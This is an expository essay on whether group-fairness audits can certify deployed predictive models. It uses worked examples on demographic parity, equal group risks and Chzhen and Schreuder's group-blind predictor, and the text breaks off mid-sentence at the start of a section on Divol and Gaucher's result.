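# Can group-fairness audits certify a deployed model?

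## What a group-fairness audit measures and what a certificate would claim

In a group-fairness audit, an auditor statistically compares a predictive model's outputs, and sometimes its errors, across groups of people such as sexes or races, and judges whether the gaps are small enough. Banks use predictive models to decide who gets a loan, and employers use them to sort job applications. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) says that the EU's AI Act and some local bias-audit laws call for statistical evidence that such systems comply with the rules.

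An audit usually involves three parties: a platform that hosts the model, users of the platform's service, and an auditor who checks the model. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes this set-up for language models that classify people or cases. The auditor can be a regulator, a consultant or even a group of users. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only submit cases and read the answers, and cannot inspect the model's weights or training data.

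The auditor ends up with a table that has one row per person. Its columns record the model's prediction, the person's group and, in some audits, a later outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid. The auditor computes a statistic for each group, takes the difference or the ratio, and compares it with a tolerance. In Pitsiorlas and colleagues' credit example, a regulator lets approval rates differ between two groups by at most δ. The auditor submits applicant profiles one at a time until the evidence supports compliance or violation, or until the query budget runs out.

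New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the city's rules for auditing hiring software. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives a worked example in which a screening tool selects 667 of 1,390 male applicants (48%) and 555 of 1,181 female applicants (47%). The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.979. An auditor can calculate this ratio without the résumés or any record of how good the candidates were.

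### The conditional expectation and the departure from it

Let X be the model's input data about a person, such as income or job history. Let S be the person's protected group, and Y the recorded result that the model predicts, such as 1 if a borrower repaid and 0 if not. A predictor f turns X into a number f(X). We call f group-blind if it does not take S as an input. Its predictions may still differ a good deal between groups, because features such as a postcode can carry much of the same information as S.

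The natural benchmark for a group-blind predictor is the true average outcome among people with the same features:

f*(x) = E[Y | X = x]

If 83 of every 100 people with features x repay their loans, f*(x) is 0.83. Statisticians call f* the Bayes-optimal predictor, because no other rule that uses X alone has a lower average squared error. In practice nobody knows f*, because a real table seldom has even two people with exactly the same features.

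The squared error of any predictor f splits into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − f*(X))²] + E[(f(X) − f*(X))²]

This follows from writing Y − f(X) as (Y − f*(X)) + (f*(X) − f(X)) and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because, among people with the same features, f*(X) − f(X) is a fixed number and Y − f*(X) averages to zero by the definition of f*.

The first part is noise, which no choice of f can change because people with identical features can have different outcomes. The second part is the departure from f*, or excess risk, and it is the only part that a better model can shrink. The raw error alone therefore doesn't determine how far a model is from f*. A credit model with a squared error of 0.20 might match f* exactly if repayment in its market is hard to predict, but be far from it if repayment is easy to predict.

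### Criteria that need only predictions and groups

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group. For two groups this means that, for every value t,

Pr(f(X) ≤ t | S = 1) = Pr(f(X) ≤ t | S = 2)

If a lender's scores satisfy demographic parity, women and men score above 0.7, and above any other cut-off, at the same rate.

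Many auditors see only a decision D, which is 1 if the model selects the person and 0 if not. Demographic parity then reduces to equal selection rates, Pr(D = 1 | S = 1) = Pr(D = 1 | S = 2). An auditor who can see scores might compare the average score in each group, as Pitsiorlas and colleagues do in one version of their test. This check is weaker than the full definition, because two groups can both average 0.5 when everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0 and half scores 1.

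The impact ratio is the form that hiring audits use. For group s it is

Pr(D = 1 | S = s) ÷ (the highest selection rate of any group)

If an employer interviews 30% of white applicants, the most selected group, and 24% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.8. When a tool only scores people, DCWP replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In its example of a "culture fit" score, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82.

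The four-fifths rule sets a threshold for this ratio. It comes from the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection, which are part of the federal regulations (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). Enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact and a ratio above 0.8 as no such evidence. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission was close to withdrawing the guidelines as of October 2026.

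None of these statistics involves Y. An auditor can compute them on the day a model goes live, before a single loan falls due.

### Criteria that need outcomes

Equalized odds, a criterion due to Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compares people who had the same outcome:

Pr(D = 1 | S = 1, Y = y) = Pr(D = 1 | S = 2, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

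The equation requires equal true positive rates across groups when y = 1 and equal false positive rates across groups when y = 0. For a lender, this means that approval rates are the same across groups among borrowers who would repay, and also among borrowers who would default.

Equal opportunity keeps only the y = 1 half:

Pr(D = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1) = Pr(D = 1 | S = 2, Y = 1)

In hiring, the equal opportunity criterion requires that men and women who would do the job well have the same chance of an interview, but it allows those chances to differ between men and women who would do it badly.

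Calibration within groups turns the conditioning around. It starts from the score and looks at the outcome:

E[Y | f(X) = v, S = s] = v, for every score v and every group s

Of the women to whom a lender's model gives a score of 0.7, 70% repay, as do 70% of the men with that score. Equal repayment rates at a given score are desirable because, according to *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), a loan officer would otherwise have a clear incentive to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently.

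All three criteria need the outcome column, which can be hard to fill. A lender does not normally find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

Every criterion so far depends only on the joint distribution of outcome, group and prediction, and does not use the features X. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious. With two groups and yes-or-no outcomes and decisions, an oblivious test can use only eight proportions, one for each combination of group, outcome and decision. Such tests take little effort to run, even on a secret model. But they give the same verdict to any two models with the same eight proportions, however differently those models treat particular applicants.

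### Equal group risks

One more criterion refers to f* directly. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, call it equality of group-wise risks, and it requires the average departure from f* to be the same in each group:

E[(f(X) − f*(X))² | S = 1] = E[(f(X) − f*(X))² | S = 2]

A lender's model satisfies the criterion if its scores miss the true repayment chances of men and of women by the same amount on average. That amount can be large, because the criterion limits only the difference between the two groups' average errors.

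An auditor cannot tell from outcomes alone whether a model meets this criterion. With data on Y, the auditor can compute the average squared error in each group, but that figure combines noise with the model's departure from f*. Suppose the squared error is 0.20 in both groups and group membership adds nothing to the prediction once X is known, so that squared error equals noise plus departure within each group. The departures could still be very unequal, with noise of 0.20 and no departure in one group, and noise of 0.05 and a departure of 0.15 in the other. To test the criterion properly, the auditor needs f* or a good estimate of it.

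### Three claims a certificate might make

A certificate issued to a model that passes the audit could be making any of three claims, and a hurried reader may well take it to make all three.

- **The sample claim:** the measured disparity is within the tolerance for the people in the auditor's table.
- **The population claim:** the disparity is within the tolerance for everyone the deployed model handles.
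- **The tracking claim:** the model's predictions are close to f*, so that E[(f(X) − f*(X))²] is small.

The sample claim is arithmetic, and anyone with the table can check it. It is also the claim that careful auditors make. Pitsiorlas and colleagues note that their compliance decisions apply to a fixed pool of held-out cases, not to a wider, unobserved population. The auditor in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) likewise has only a pool of cases that the model has labelled.

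Generalizing from the sample to the population requires statistical inference and some assurance that the sample resembles future applicants. In a small group, a single selection can change the result. In DCWP's screening example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.789 against white men, the most selected category. This ratio falls below the four-fifths threshold, but if the tool had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90, above the threshold. The ratios also leave out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. More data and better records would help with both problems.

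It is much less clear that they would help with the tracking claim. An auditor could know the selection rate of every group in the whole deployed population exactly and still have no estimate of the distance between f and f*. The question is therefore whether the sample and population claims, once established, support the tracking claim at all.

The tracking claim matters because it concerns individuals. An applicant whose features go with a 90% chance of repayment has some reason to expect a score near 0.9, and a certificate that the model treats people properly encourages her to believe she got one. But the claim does not define fairness. A model can match f* and still select far more people from one group than from another, and a lender might depart from f* on purpose to narrow that gap.

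### A running example

We can compute all these quantities exactly in a small artificial case. Let X be a number between 0 and 1, such as a rescaled measure of credit history. The two groups are the same size. In group 1, X is uniform, so every value is equally common. In group 2, X has density 2x, so high values are more common than low ones. In both groups, a person with X = x has Y = 1 with probability x.

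It follows that f*(x) = x. Knowing a person's group adds nothing once X is known, an assumption that Kleinberg and colleagues also make in their model. The groups do differ in their base rates, meaning their average outcomes:

- Group 1: ∫ x dx = 1/2
- Group 2: ∫ x · 2x dx = 2/3

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The most accurate group-blind predictor, f*, averages 1/2 in one group and 2/3 in the other, so it does not satisfy demographic parity here and would fail a strict test.

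The noise is the average of x(1 − x), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability x. It is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 in group 1 and 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 in group 2. So even f* has a squared error of 1/6.

Now take a lazy predictor that gives everyone a score of 1/2. Every outcome is 0 or 1, so every prediction is off by exactly 1/2 and the squared error is 1/4 in both groups. Subtracting the noise leaves a departure of 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12 in each. This predictor satisfies demographic parity, because everyone gets the same score, and it satisfies equal group risks, because 1/12 equals 1/12. It ignores X completely. (It does fail calibration in group 2, where people with a score of 1/2 repay two-thirds of the time.)

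Any auditor would notice if every prediction were 1/2. But Chzhen and Schreuder showed that a predictor can vary with X, satisfy both criteria and still differ from f*.

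## Building a predictor that passes demographic parity and equal group risks

Demographic parity fixes what share of each group gets a given score, but not which people get it. A lender can therefore satisfy it while choosing well in one group and badly in the other. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) raised this objection in *Fairness Through Awareness*, nine years before Chzhen and Schreuder's paper. In one of their examples, a hostile firm picks unqualified members of a minority, lets them fail, and uses their record to justify turning the group away in future. A less malicious firm might pick minority members at random and produce the same bad record by accident. Dwork and colleagues had also heard of firms that took less care to invite the strongest minority candidates when they were audited on how many they interviewed.

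Ignorance can have the same effect. Suppose the most talented members of one group tend to go into engineering, while the most talented members of the other tend to go into finance. An employer who knows only about the second group's tendency and recruits people with a background in economics gets the strongest people from that group and weaker people from the other, possibly at equal rates. Dwork and colleagues attribute this mistake to the employer's failure to consider group membership. Hardt and colleagues add that this kind of uneven selection can arise naturally when a developer has little or no training data on one group.

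To quantify the objection in the running example, suppose a lender gives each member of group 1 a score equal to their true chance of repayment, x, and gives each member of group 2 a random number between 0 and 1. Scores are then uniform between 0 and 1 in both groups, so demographic parity holds at every cut-off. The departure from f* is zero in group 1 and 1/6 in group 2, where a predictor that scores everyone 1/2 would have half that departure.

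Equal group risks would rule this lender out, because its risk is 0 in one group and 1/6 in the other. A ban on using S would rule it out too, since the lender has to know who belongs to which group. Chzhen and Schreuder impose both conditions on top of parity. The two conditions make it hard for a developer to favour one group with better predictions, but even combined with parity they don't force a model towards f*. A model can also meet all three by being equally inaccurate in both groups, and it doesn't have to be constant to do so.

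### Why non-constant examples are hard to find

A group-blind predictor with parity is easy to find in two special cases. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, every group-blind predictor satisfies parity, including f*. If the features reveal the group exactly, a developer can write one formula for the feature values that occur in group 1 and another for those that occur in group 2. The ban on using S as an input then has no effect, because the model can treat the groups differently without it.

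Real data usually lie between these cases, where the obvious approaches fail. Chzhen and Schreuder give an example with normally distributed features, where the groups have different means and group 2 has twice the variance of group 1. A linear score with coefficients β has variance ‖β‖² in group 1 and 2‖β‖² in group 2. Parity requires these variances to be equal, which happens only if every coefficient is zero. So a lender who looks for the most accurate linear model that satisfies parity will get a constant, even if f* is linear.

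Very coarse features cause a similar problem. Suppose a model uses only whether an applicant owns a home, and 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 do. If homeowners and renters get different scores, 60% of group 1 but only 40% of group 2 get the homeowners' score, which violates parity. A group-blind predictor can therefore satisfy parity here only by giving every applicant the same score.

Chzhen and Schreuder say that, to their knowledge, their predictor is the first explicit non-constant one to satisfy both demographic parity and equal group risks without using S. It needs a nonlinear score and features that vary more finely than home ownership.

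### Subtracting one feature distribution from the other

Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the densities of the features in the two groups. The construction begins with the difference p₁(x) − p₂(x). Where it is positive, group 1 is over-represented, and we call this set of feature values region 1. Where it is negative, group 2 is over-represented, and we call this region 2. (Mathematicians know this split as the Jordan decomposition.)

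Group 1's excess is p₁ − p₂ on region 1, and group 2's excess is p₂ − p₁ on region 2. Both densities integrate to 1, so p₁ − p₂ integrates to 0 and the two excesses have the same total size.

In the running example the difference is 1 − 2x. Region 1 is everything below 1/2 and region 2 is everything above. The sizes of the excesses are

- Group 1: ∫ (1 − 2x) dx from 0 to 1/2, which is 1/4
- Group 2: ∫ (2x − 1) dx from 1/2 to 1, which is 1/4

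So three-quarters of each group's distribution is common to both, and the groups differ only in the remaining quarter.

Chzhen and Schreuder show in a lemma that a group-blind predictor f satisfies demographic parity exactly when its outputs have the same distribution over group 1's excess as over group 2's excess.

The proof is short. Pick a cut-off t and consider the set of feature values where f(x) ≤ t. The share of group 1 that scores at or below t is the integral of p₁ over this set, and the share of group 2 is the integral of p₂ over the same set. Subtracting gives

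Pr(f(X) ≤ t | S = 1) − Pr(f(X) ≤ t | S = 2) = (group 1's excess where f ≤ t) − (group 2's excess where f ≤ t)

The common part has cancelled. Parity means that the left side is zero for every t, and the matching condition means that the right side is, so each implies the other.

The cancellation depends on f being group-blind. If f took S as an input, two people with the same features could get different scores, and the set where f ≤ t would differ between the groups.

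The lemma is useful because regions 1 and 2 do not overlap, so a developer can choose any scores in region 1 and then arrange the scores in region 2 to match. In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) credit the lemma to Chzhen and Schreuder and use it to find the most accurate group-blind predictor with parity, a problem the 2020 paper left open. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) extend the lemma to models that only roughly satisfy parity. They penalize the mismatch between a model's outputs over the two excesses.

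### Matching people by rank

The rest of the construction decides which scores to give in each region. Chzhen and Schreuder do this by rank:

1. Within each region, rank people by f*, counting only the excess. Let F₁(v) be the share of group 1's excess with f* at or below v, and F₂(v) the same for group 2's excess. Someone in region 1 whose true chance is v has rank F₁(v), a number between 0 and 1.
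2. Choose a function Q that turns ranks into scores. It can be any continuous function that never decreases.
3. Give a person with features x the score Q(F₁(f*(x))) in region 1 and Q(F₂(f*(x))) in region 2. Where the two densities are equal, keep f*(x).

In each group's excess, a tenth of the people have ranks below 0.1, half have ranks below 0.5, and so on. Since Q gives equal ranks equal scores, the scores have the same distribution over both excesses, and parity follows from the lemma. This holds for every choice of Q, so the construction gives a family of predictors with parity.

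The argument requires ranks to be spread evenly between 0 and 1, which happens only if no single value of f* accounts for a positive share of either excess. Chzhen and Schreuder assume this, calling the distributions "non-atomic", and also assume finite second moments so that average squared gaps exist. The home-ownership model violates the non-atomic assumption because everyone in a region has the same f* and so the same rank. A model that uses incomes, balances and account ages comes much closer to satisfying it.

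Equal group risks requires a particular Q. Let F₁⁻¹(u) be the true chance of the person at rank u in region 1, and F₂⁻¹(u) that of the person at rank u in region 2. These are the quantile functions of f* over the two excesses. Chzhen and Schreuder set the score to their average:

Q(u) = ½ [F₁⁻¹(u) + F₂⁻¹(u)]

For example, two people at the same rank, one in each region, have true chances of 0.2 and 0.9, and both get a score of 0.55. The first person's score is 0.35 too high and the second's is 0.35 too low, so the squared gap between score and true chance is the same for both. This holds at every rank, so the average squared gap is the same in both regions.

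The same subtraction as in the lemma then extends the result to the whole groups:

E[(f(X) − f*(X))² | S = 1] − E[(f(X) − f*(X))² | S = 2] = (the squared gap integrated over group 1's excess) − (the same over group 2's excess) = 0

The common part of the two distributions contributes equally to both groups' risks, because neither f nor f* takes S as an input. Chzhen and Schreuder state the proof in terms of optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. In these terms, the scores over each excess form a distribution midway between the two distributions of f*, and so equally far from both.

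The gaps in this proof can be large. The gap at each rank is half the difference between the true chances of the two people matched there, so it is large whenever region 1 contains mostly poor risks and region 2 mostly good ones.

### Scores in the running example

Chzhen and Schreuder illustrate their predictor with normally distributed features and an S-shaped f*. We instead apply their construction to the running example, where f*(x) = x and everything has a simple formula.

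Integrating the excesses and dividing by their size, 1/4, gives the ranks:

- Below 1/2: F₁(x) = 4x(1 − x)
- Above 1/2: F₂(x) = (2x − 1)²

Solving these for x gives the quantile functions, F₁⁻¹(u) = (1 − √(1 − u))/2 and F₂⁻¹(u) = (1 + √u)/2. Their average is

Q(u) = (2 + √u − √(1 − u))/4

Putting the ranks back into Q gives the predictor:

- For x below 1/2: f(x) = (1 + 2x + 2√(x(1 − x)))/4
- For x above 1/2: f(x) = (1 + 2x − 2√(x(1 − x)))/4

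| True chance x | Rank in own region | True chance at the same rank in the other region | Score f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 0.49 | 0.9996 | 0.9999 | 0.745 |
| 0.51 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.255 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The score rises from 0.25 to 0.75 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then drops back to 0.25 and rises to 0.75 again. An applicant with a 25% chance of repaying scores 0.59, higher than an applicant with a 90% chance. Between x = 0.49 and x = 0.51, the score falls by 0.49 even though the true chance of repaying rises by two percentage points.

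We can check parity at a cut-off of 1/2. The score is at or below 1/2 when x is between 0 and 0.146, and again when x is between 0.5 and 0.854. In group 1, where X is uniform, the share of people in these two intervals is

0.146 + (0.854 − 0.5) = 0.5

In group 2 the share of people below x is x², so the total is

0.146² + (0.854² − 0.5²) = 0.021 + 0.479 = 0.5

The two shares are equal, and the same algebra works at any other cut-off. For every t between 1/4 and 3/4, the share scoring at or below t is 2t − 1/2 in both groups, so each group's scores are uniform between 1/4 and 3/4. An auditor who plotted them would see two identical, unremarkable distributions.

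For the departure, subtract x from f(x) and square. On both sides of 1/2 the result is

(f(x) − x)² = (1 + 4|1 − 2x|√(x(1 − x)))/16

The integral of |1 − 2x|√(x(1 − x)) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so the average squared gap in group 1 is (1 + 4/6)/16 = 5/48, or about 0.104. In group 2 we weight by 2x. The squared gap is symmetric around x = 1/2, so the extra weight above 1/2 offsets the lower weight below it. The average is therefore also 5/48, and the predictor satisfies equal group risks exactly.

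A predictor that always outputs 1/2 also passes both tests, and its departure from f* is 1/12, or 4/48. The elaborate predictor's departure is 5/48, so it is further from f* than a model that ignores the applicant. Its typical error, the square root of 5/48, is about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The extra 1/48 is the variance of the scores. Within each group, the scores average 1/2 and have zero correlation with the true chances, so their variation around 1/2 only adds to the error.

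Among all group-blind predictors with parity, averaging the two quantile functions gives the smallest average squared gap over the two excesses. The gap there averages 0.112, against 0.125 for the constant. But the excesses make up only a quarter of each group. The other three-quarters get whatever score goes with their features, and the constant does much better for them.

So demographic parity and equal group risks don't usefully limit how far a model can be from f*, even when both hold exactly in the whole population and the model varies with the features. The numbers are specific to this example, and with other distributions the predictor might beat the best constant. An auditor who knows only that a model passed both tests cannot tell whether it does.

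### What an auditor could measure

Since nobody knows f*, a real auditor has to fall back on the squared error against recorded outcomes. Within group s, this can contain a cross term as well as noise and the departure:

E[(Y − f(X))² | S = s] = E[(Y − f*(X))² | S = s] + E[(f*(X) − f(X))² | S = s] + 2E[(Y − f*(X))(f*(X) − f(X)) | S = s]

The last term, the cross term, averages to zero over the whole population but not necessarily within a group. It also averages to zero within each group if Y is independent of S given X, meaning that people with the same features have the same chance of repaying whatever their group.

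If that condition fails, the cross term can make equal departures look unequal. Suppose everyone in two equally large groups has the same features, and 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 repay. Then f* is 0.5 for everyone. A model that scores everyone 0.7 has a departure of 0.04 in each group, and the noise, measured from f*, is 0.25 in each. But the squared error is 0.25 in group 1 and 0.33 in group 2, so an auditor who compares squared errors would report a gap even though equal group risks holds exactly.

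The condition holds in the running example, and the noise is 1/6 in both groups. The squared error of f in each group is therefore 1/6 + 5/48 = 13/48, or about 0.271. An auditor who compared measured errors across groups would also pass this model.

Unequal noise is a more common difficulty. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that a linear model's error on a group is its distance from the best linear model for that group plus the group's noise variance. A developer can therefore use the best linear model for one group and still get a larger error on that group than on the other, if the first group's outcomes are hard enough to predict.

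Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error further into noise, bias and variance. Bias is how far the average model trained on such data is from the best possible prediction, and variance is how much the model changes from one training sample to another. Their best possible prediction can use the group as well as the features, so it isn't quite f*, and no cross term appears. They recommend estimating the variance by retraining the model on resampled data. Noise and bias are hard to separate when the features are continuous or numerous, and no estimate of the noise is guaranteed to converge without further assumptions about the data.

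They also prove that if noise differs between groups, a developer can equalize the expected errors only by collecting more information or by accepting more bias or variance than the best possible model has. An audit that requires equal measured errors could therefore reward a lender for making its predictions worse in the group with less noise.

Capping the error in each group is a stricter test than comparing errors across groups. *Fair Regression* (2019) defines bounded group loss, which requires every group's average loss against recorded outcomes to be at most ζ. Chzhen and Schreuder cite this work as using a notion similar to theirs, but the two criteria give different results here. With squared error and ζ = 0.20, the running example's f fails at 0.271 and the constant predictor fails at 0.25, while f* passes at 0.167.

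We could pick a cap of 0.20 only because we knew that the noise was 0.167. An auditor who doesn't know the noise might set a cap that rejects even f*.

### The model ends up guessing the group

Chzhen and Schreuder argue that their own predictor is unsuitable for real-world use, even though it meets three formal fairness requirements (parity, equal group risks and the ban on S). They object to how it treats individuals. The predictor uses the features to infer which group a person more likely belongs to, then treats them as a member of that group. A member of a disadvantaged group whose features are more typical of the other group gets the other group's adjustment, which may leave them worse off than before.

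The running example has many such people. Group 1 has the lower base rate, so a parity requirement would normally be meant to help it. The predictor raises scores below x = 1/2, where group 1 is over-represented, and lowers them above. But half of group 1 is above 1/2, and a member with a 75% chance of repaying gets a score of 0.41. Meanwhile, a quarter of group 2 is below 1/2 and gets higher scores. Group 1's average score is 1/2, the same as its base rate, so the group gains nothing on average because the decreases for its members above 1/2 offset the increases for those below.

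The guess doesn't need to be confident, either. Among people with x = 0.51, about 49.5% belong to group 1 and 50.5% to group 2. The predictor treats them all as members of group 2 and scores them about 0.255.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, found the same behaviour as in this contrived predictor in a method that developers could use. The method trains a classifier with access to group labels, pushes it towards equal selection rates, and then withholds the labels when the classifier makes its decisions.

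They first tried it on 2,000 simulated job candidates. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged about 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair, which had not affected hiring. The trained classifier brought the hiring rates of men and women almost level by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the employer would previously have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience to have been hired before.

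Few employers would use hair length in a model, so Lipton and colleagues also used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, and the researchers created a bias by relabelling 25% of the admitted women as rejected. They trained on half of the records and tested on the rest. The parity method changed 43 applicants from admitted to rejected. Five were women, all with features more typical of men in the data.

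Five people is a small number, and the bias was artificial. But the method harmed some of the people it was supposed to help even though the features in this case carried little information about gender. A model trained to predict gender from them achieved an AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Lipton and colleagues also point out a bad incentive. A developer who has to reach parity without using S can improve the result by adding features that predict the group, even if they have little to do with the outcome. An auditor who compares selection rates would see only that the model had moved closer to parity.

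The theory suggests that a better group-blind design would not avoid the problem. Divol and Gaucher show, for two groups and under mild conditions, that the most accurate group-blind predictor with parity also depends on how strongly a person's features point to one group or the other. Developers can build such predictors from standard estimates. Generali Lince and colleagues use estimates of f* and of each person's group probabilities to adjust an existing model's scores without retraining it. So a certified model could well contain a guess about each person's group, although a developer who aims for accuracy would do better than Chzhen and Schreuder's predictor.

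Chzhen and Schreuder blame the ban on using S rather than parity itself. They propose letting the model use a separate prediction rule for each group, so that nobody gets the wrong group's adjustment because their features resemble that group's. Lipton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for yes-or-no decisions. They argue that when the features fully reveal the group, a group-blind rule should be at least as legally suspect as one that uses the group directly. A lender may be unable to follow this advice, though, because, as Divol and Gaucher note, the law may forbid direct use of the protected attribute or the lender may not have it when an application arrives.

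## What demographic parity costs in accuracy and in ordering

Chzhen and Schreuder's predictor is further from f* than necessary. But whenever the groups differ in their average f*, every predictor with demographic parity is some distance from f*, and a few lines of algebra give a minimum for that distance.

### A lower bound on the departure

Let m₁ and m₂ be the averages of f* in the two groups, and let p₁ and p₂ now stand for the groups' shares of the population. Under parity the scores have the same average in both groups, which we call c. In group s, the scores therefore miss f* by c − mₛ on average. A mean squared gap is never smaller than the square of the mean gap, so

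E[(f(X) − f*(X))²] ≥ p₁(c − m₁)² + p₂(c − m₂)²

The right side is smallest when c is the overall average, p₁m₁ + p₂m₂, and substituting this value gives

E[(f(X) − f*(X))²] ≥ p₁p₂(m₁ − m₂)²

In the running example the averages are 1/2 and 2/3, so the bound is 1/4 × (1/6)² = 1/144, and the typical miss is at least the square root of that, 1/12. When the two groups are the same size, the typical miss is at least half the gap between their averages. For example, if a lender has two equally large groups with true repayment rates of 90% and 80%, a model with parity has a typical miss of at least five percentage points.

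A passed parity test can therefore count against the tracking claim. If an auditor knows that m₁ and m₂ differ and finds exact parity, the model cannot be f*. The proof uses only the equality of average scores, so it also covers models that take S as an input and audits that compare only averages. If the audit lets the averages differ by up to δ, where δ is smaller than |m₁ − m₂|, the bound becomes p₁p₂(|m₁ − m₂| − δ)². A tolerance of 0.05 roughly halves the bound in the running example, from 0.0069 to 0.0034.

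However, m₁ and m₂ are averages of an unknown function. They equal the base rates if people with the same features have the same chance of repaying in either group, as in the running example. Otherwise, the base rates can be a misleading guide to m₁ and m₂. For example, if the features have the same distribution in both groups, m₁ equals m₂ even when the base rates differ.

*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) proves a version that uses base rates directly. Under parity, the two groups' squared errors against recorded outcomes add up to at least half the squared gap in base rates. This result needs no assumption about the features, but it bounds the raw error, which noise often pushes well above the bound even without parity. In the running example, the bound is 1/72, while the errors of f* already add up to 1/3.

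Zhao also warns that a minority can lose accuracy while overall accuracy barely changes. If group 2 made up only 5% of the population in the running example, the bound would fall to 0.0013. But at the common average that minimizes overall error, the scores would be off by 0.158 on average for group 2 and by 0.008 for group 1.

### Keeping everyone's rank within their group

How close to the bound can a developer get? If the model may use S, the answer is known exactly. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, independently found the most accurate predictor with parity:

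1. Rank each person within their own group by the best available prediction.
2. Find the prediction at that same rank in every group.
3. Give the person the average of these predictions, weighted by the groups' shares.

Suppose there are two equally large groups of job candidates, and the candidate at the 70th percentile has a market salary of $40,000 in one group and $50,000 in the other. Both candidates get a predicted salary of $45,000, and the order of candidates within each group stays the same.

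"Best available prediction" here means E[Y | X, S], which can use the group. In the running example it equals f*, because the group adds nothing once X is known. A person with true chance x has rank x in group 1 and rank x² in group 2. At rank u the true chances are u in group 1 and √u in group 2, so the common score is (u + √u)/2. Putting the ranks back in gives

- g(x, 1) = (x + √x)/2
- g(x, 2) = (x + x²)/2

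Each group's distribution moves halfway to the other's, so the departure in each group is ∫ (√u − u)²/4 du = 1/120. This is slightly above the bound of 1/144 because the bound accounts only for the difference in averages, and the distributions also differ in shape.

So g passes the same two tests as Chzhen and Schreuder's f, demographic parity and equal group risks, with 8% of f's departure. Every applicant's score under g is within 0.125 of the true chance, while every score under f is off by at least 0.25.

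The group risks of g are equal only because the groups are the same size. A weighted average lies closer to the larger group, so with an 80/20 split the smaller group's departure would be 16 times the larger group's. An audit that required equal group risks would then reject the most accurate predictor that satisfies demographic parity.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, show that the ranking method works for a broad class of losses, not only squared error. For these losses, the optimal fair predictor preserves the order within each group and gives the same score to people who have the same rank in different groups. The averaging formula also holds for cross-entropy, a common loss for yes-or-no outcomes. Absolute error generally has no simple formula, and Feng and colleagues estimate the shared score distribution from data.

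In practice, a developer starts from an imperfect model and estimates the ranks from people whose outcomes may be unknown. Chzhen and colleagues prove that the largest gap between the groups' score distributions is then, in expectation, at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of people in the smaller of the groups' samples. When N is 10,000, this bound is 0.06. The guarantee holds for any starting model, even one that cannot predict the outcome at all. A developer could therefore get a parity certificate for either a good model or a useless one by running the same final step.

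### Why a group-blind predictor must reorder people

A developer who enforces parity without using S can lose the ordering within groups as well as accuracy. Divol and Gaucher prove that if f* lacks parity, and no feature value rules out either group, then no group-blind predictor with parity preserves the order of f* within groups. Preserving order means that of two people in the same group, the one with the higher f* always gets a strictly higher score, so a constant predictor fails too.

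The idea of the proof is to compare ranks. Suppose a group-blind predictor has parity and preserves order, and take features x that put a person at the 70th percentile of scores. By parity, that score is at the 70th percentile in both groups. Since the predictor preserves order, f*(x) must also be at the 70th percentile of f* in both groups. The same reasoning applies to every x, because people with those features exist in both groups. But then f* has the same distribution in both groups, which contradicts the assumption that it lacks parity. (Divol and Gaucher's full proof also handles scores that many people share.)

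In the running example, an applicant with a true chance of 0.5 is at the 50th percentile of group 1 but the 25th percentile of group 2, so no single score can have the right rank in both groups. The predictor g avoids this contradiction by giving the applicant 0.60 if they are in group 1 and 0.375 if they are in group 2.

We can calculate how often Chzhen and Schreuder's f puts people in the wrong order, which the theorem doesn't quantify. For two randomly drawn members of the same group, f reverses their order 39% of the time in group 1 and 33% of the time in group 2. Random scores would do so half the time.

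Yes-or-no decisions have a similar problem. Divol and Gaucher show that, under mild conditions, the most accurate group-blind classifier that satisfies demographic parity either changes decisions in only one direction or creates what they call envy. In a case of envy, the parity correction takes a place from one candidate and gives one to a weaker candidate from the same group.

### The most accurate group-blind predictor

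Divol and Gaucher's solution to the problem that Chzhen and Schreuder left open uses two numbers about each person, f*(x) and a measure of how strongly the features point to one group:

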